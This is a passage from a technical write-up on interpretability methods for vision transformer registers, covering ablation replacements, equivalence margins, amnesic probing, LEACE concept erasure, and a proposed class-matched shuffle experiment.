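The claim covers 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three replacements, three tasks and four models. The claim that all of them stay within the margin is supported only if each passes its own test. This requires no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure leaves the claim unsupported.

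A margin of 1 point isn't equally strict for every task, either. In the small DINOv3, it is about 3% of the classification drop from zeroing. In the small DINOv2, zeroing lowers correspondence by 4.8 points, so the same margin is about 21% of the drop. An experimenter could instead set the margin at 10% of the drop from zeroing. For correspondence in the small DINOv2, that margin would be 0.48 points, and the 0.6-point drop from shuffling would exceed it.

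A small average drop can also hide a large effect on a few images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each CLIP neuron they studied had a significant effect, through later attention heads, on less than 2% of images. If a register's content mattered for 2% of the test images and replacing it lowered accuracy on those by 30 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points. Checking whether the images that changed from right to wrong have anything in common would help detect this.

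### What each pattern of results permits

All four replacements are total ablations if shuffling uses unrelated donors and the replacement happens after every block. So if performance holds under any one of them, the task doesn't need the replaced content. A drop doesn't prove dependence, because spoofing may have caused it.

In the table, "harmless" means the result passed an equivalence test, and "harmful" means a clear loss beyond the margin. Any other result needs more data. Each interpretation applies only to the model, task and readout tested.

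| Zero | Mean | Noise | Shuffle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless | The content isn't needed, and the zeros caused the damage. The content may still be used or have a copy elsewhere. Most DINO register results fit this pattern. |
| harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful | The content isn't needed, but wrong values mislead the network. Look for a second copy. |
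| harmful | harmless | harmless | harmful | The content isn't needed, but a real signal from the wrong image misleads the network. |
| harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | The content isn't needed. The noise probably breaks correlations that later blocks expect. |
| harmful | harmful | harmless | harmless | The content isn't needed. The average is probably an implausible activation, or the means were pooled by mistake. |
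| harmful | harmful | harmful | harmless | The content isn't needed, but the later blocks need a realistic activation. First rule out donors from the same class. |
| harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | The content isn't needed. This combination is odd enough to justify checking the code. |
| harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | The content may be needed, or every replacement may insert something harmful. Try a trained constant. |
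| harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | The task needs neither the content nor a plausible activation, or the replacement never reached the token. Run a positive control. |
| harmless | at least one of these three is harmful | | | The content isn't needed. Zero happens to be a tolerable value, and the harmful replacements insert something worse. |

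## Removing only the class information from a token

Shuffling a register replaces everything it holds about the image, so if performance drops, we can't tell which content mattered. For example, a classifier that takes the registers as input might use them for the object's class or for the picture's style. Even if accuracy doesn't drop, the later blocks may still use the class information. Both cases require an intervention that changes only the token's class information.

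### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a probe to choose what to delete. A linear probe with weight matrix $W$ responds only to certain directions in the activation $h$. The following projection removes them:

$$P = I - W^+W, \qquad WPh = 0$$

Here $W^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. After the projection, that probe's scores no longer depend on the activation, but a new probe may still decode the same property from other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the projected activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe scored at most one point above always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

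They applied it to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. The activations have 768 entries. For each grammatical property, they compared INLP with removing the same number of random directions:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after INLP | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
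| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can decode phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, yet removing this information does not reduce word prediction accuracy, which is normally about 94%. Grammatical relations have the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them causes the largest drop in word prediction. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage has a magnitude of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, since even a value of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence that a model can encode information without depending on it for prediction.

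In the first row, removing 738 random directions causes a drop of 82 points, nearly as large as INLP's 87, because only 30 directions remain. For coarse parts of speech, random removal causes a drop of 4 points and INLP a drop of 32, so most of that damage depends on which directions INLP removed.

Experiments on vision models need this control too. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* reports that removing random directions from the output of CLIP ViT-L/14 severely lowers its ImageNet accuracy, while removing the same number of directions identified as noise has no effect. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023), the researchers trained a probe for each token of a ViT-B/32 and removed tokens in order of their probe scores. The scores did not significantly predict how much a token mattered to the classification.

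INLP also shares a flaw with zero-ablation. For a register $h = \mu + \delta$, the projection gives

$$Ph = P\mu + P\delta$$

so it sets the average to zero along the removed directions as well. For a register with a large $\mu$, this could do damage that has nothing to do with class. Using $\mu + P(h - \mu)$ avoids the problem, because it changes only the deviation.

### Erasing a class in one step

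*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that keeps the average and needs no trained probes. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. To erase a class label, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal:

$$r(h) = h - A^+ Q A\,(h - \mu)$$

The matrix $A$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, and $Q$ keeps only the directions along which the rescaled class averages differ. $A^+$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $h$. Of all affine maps that make the class averages equal, this one changes the activations least on average.

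With $k$ classes, LEACE removes at most $k - 1$ directions. To erase part-of-speech information (18 classes) from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so someone using only INLP could have identified the wrong part of the network.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes pose a difficulty for registers. Their averages can differ along up to 999 directions, but a register has only 384 entries in ViT-S and 768 in ViT-B. If the class averages differ along all of them, $Q$ is the identity matrix and

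$$r(h) = h - (h - \mu) = \mu$$

When the class averages differ along every direction in the token's space, erasing the class is the same as mean-substitution. Even if the true averages differ along fewer directions, sampling error would probably make the estimated averages differ along the rest. An experimenter who wants to preserve the register's other content needs coarser labels, such as twenty groups of classes, whose averages would differ along at most 19 directions.

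The eraser also has to act after every block. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information. A register could likewise regain the class from the patches. The LEACE team's *concept scrubbing* addresses this by fitting an eraser at each layer in turn, using activations computed with the earlier erasers in place. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, a result that would have greatly overstated the importance of parts of speech.

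There seems to be no published experiment that applies linear erasure to the tokens inside a vision transformer, but this is based only on a brief search of preprints.

### Removing too much or too little

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to features that only correlate with the property it is trained to detect, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

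Suppose that one entry of a register codes for cat or dog and another for indoors or outdoors. Cats are more often indoors, so the probe learns the weights (2, 1). Projecting out this direction changes a pure class signal as follows:

$$(1,\ 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (1, 0) - \tfrac{2}{5}(2, 1) = (0.2,\ -0.4)$$

The projection leaves a fifth of the class signal in its own entry and moves some of it into the entry for the setting. It also damages the setting signal, changing a pure setting signal (0, 1) to (−0.4, 0.8). If a second round of INLP removes the one remaining direction, it erases both signals completely.

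In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP could lower the accuracy of a classifier that didn't use the erased property. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly take that drop as evidence that the classifier used the property. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but if cats and dogs differ in how often they are indoors, their class averages differ in the setting entry, and LEACE also removes part of the setting signal.

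Linear erasure can also leave class information behind. Suppose a register holds +1 for cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and −1 for dogs indoors and cats outdoors, with equal numbers of each. Both classes average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But a later block can still work out the class by combining the register's value with the setting, indoors or outdoors, which it gets from the patches. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws a related distinction between erasing an attribute overall and erasing it within each group of a second label. There is some evidence that this concern applies to DINO, since Lee and colleagues list handwritten digits in DINOv2 among the known examples of nonlinear representations.

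Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT. They changed whether the model represented a sentence's subject as singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and *selectivity* measures how well it preserved another property. Both run from 0 to 1.

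INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the activation towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP's completeness was lower because every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so an activation with number erased doesn't correspond to any real input. The probes used for checking weren't trained on such activations, so INLP's low score may partly be an artifact of the measurement. Either way, switching a property to another real value is easier to interpret than trying to erase it.

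### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction may combine features that the network uses with features it does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively, then studied a linear probe that separates true from false statements at layer 20.

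They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first was by how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's weights $w$, measured as $|w \cdot d_i|$. The second was by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

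They then removed sets of features by subtracting each one's contribution from the original activation:

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. This avoids the reconstruction error that complicates Varma and colleagues' experiments on registers. The table shows how many answers flipped and how far the probe's own score moved, relative to normal, after they removed 16 features:

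| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score on actual inputs | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Rank high for both probe and model | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Align best with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's answer is most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a general breakdown. The best-aligned features moved the probe's score three times as far as the features that ranked high for both, but flipped half as many answers. They also removed more of the activation's length (13.9% versus 5.7%), so the size of the change to the activation can't explain why they flipped fewer answers.

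The title claims more than these results show. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use at least part of what this probe decodes. The features in the first row of the table also support this, because they had the largest effect on both the probe and the model. The experiment shows that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter. Tiwari and colleagues recognise this narrower conclusion in their text. They tested mainly one model, one layer and one task.

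Subtracting $f_i d_i$ also sets a feature to zero instead of to its average. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high for both changed 86 of 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%), but only 4 of 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). A constant shift towards "False" could produce this pattern. Subtracting $(f_i - \bar f_i)\,d_i$, where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average, would test whether the flips depend on information about the individual statement.

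### A class-matched shuffle

For registers, an experimenter can change the class without erasing anything. The idea is to replace an image's registers once with those of another image from the same class, and once with those of an image from a different class. If $A$ is the task's accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{same}})}_{\text{other image details}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}})}_{\text{class content}}$$

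Both donors supply real registers, so an implausible activation can't explain a difference between them. This also avoids the problem with 1,000 classes, because the method doesn't have to find class directions. The steps are:

1. For each test image, choose one donor from the same class and one from another class. Exclude the image itself and near-duplicates.
2. Replace all four registers after every block with those of each donor in turn, and score the result with a fixed classifier.
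3. Run the test image again with the registers fixed at their means.
4. Record accuracy, the margin of the correct class, and the score of the other-class donor's class.
5. Repeat with new donors and compare the conditions image by image.

Mean-substitution is necessary because the experimenter uses the true label to choose the same-class donor, so that donor can give the network information about the right answer and may even raise accuracy above normal. Comparing the same-class and different-class donors therefore shows whether the network uses class content, while comparing them with the mean helps show whether it needs that content.

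In the earlier example, the readout gives half weight to one of two copies of the class. The margin stays at 1.5 with a same-class donor, but falls to 1.0 with the mean and to 0.5 with a donor from the other class. Accuracy does not change in any of the three cases.

| Hypothesis | Same-class donor | Other-class donor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later blocks ignore the registers' content | no change | no change | no change |
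| The task needs their class content | accuracy holds or rises | accuracy falls, donor's class gains | accuracy falls |
| The network uses their class content but has another copy | margin holds or rises | margin falls, donor's class gains | accuracy holds |
| The task needs only other image details | accuracy falls | accuracy falls equally | accuracy falls |

Existing results suggest that the DINO tasks don't depend on the registers' content, because neither mean-substitution nor an ordinary shuffle, which takes nearly all of its donors from other classes, does much harm. Whether the network uses the class content is still unknown. Using same-class donors is the informative new condition, because the small models misclassify about a third of the images and a useful hint could correct some of these errors. DINOv3's R3 is the best register to test because it has the most decodable class information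 before the last block.

One weakness is that images of the same class share more than their class. Two photographs of ducks probably both show water, so a duck's registers may fit another duck's patches better because of the water. A cleaner comparison would paste a duck and a sparrow onto the same background and use the two composites as donors. Their registers should differ mainly in what the bird contributes.

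The class-matched shuffle is a proposal, though an equivalent experiment may exist under another name. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did something related with ordinary image tokens. They ran an image and an edited copy without a particular visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replaced the tokens at the cue's location with those from the edited copy and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

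$$\frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{tokens replaced})}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{edited copy})}$$

where $z$ is the score of the class predicted for the original image. A value near 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's effect, and a value near 0 means that it leaves the effect in place. They found that the value eventually collapses in later layers, after the cue's influence has spread to other tokens. A class-matched shuffle that started late could miss class information from the registers for the same reason, so the replacement should begin after the first block.
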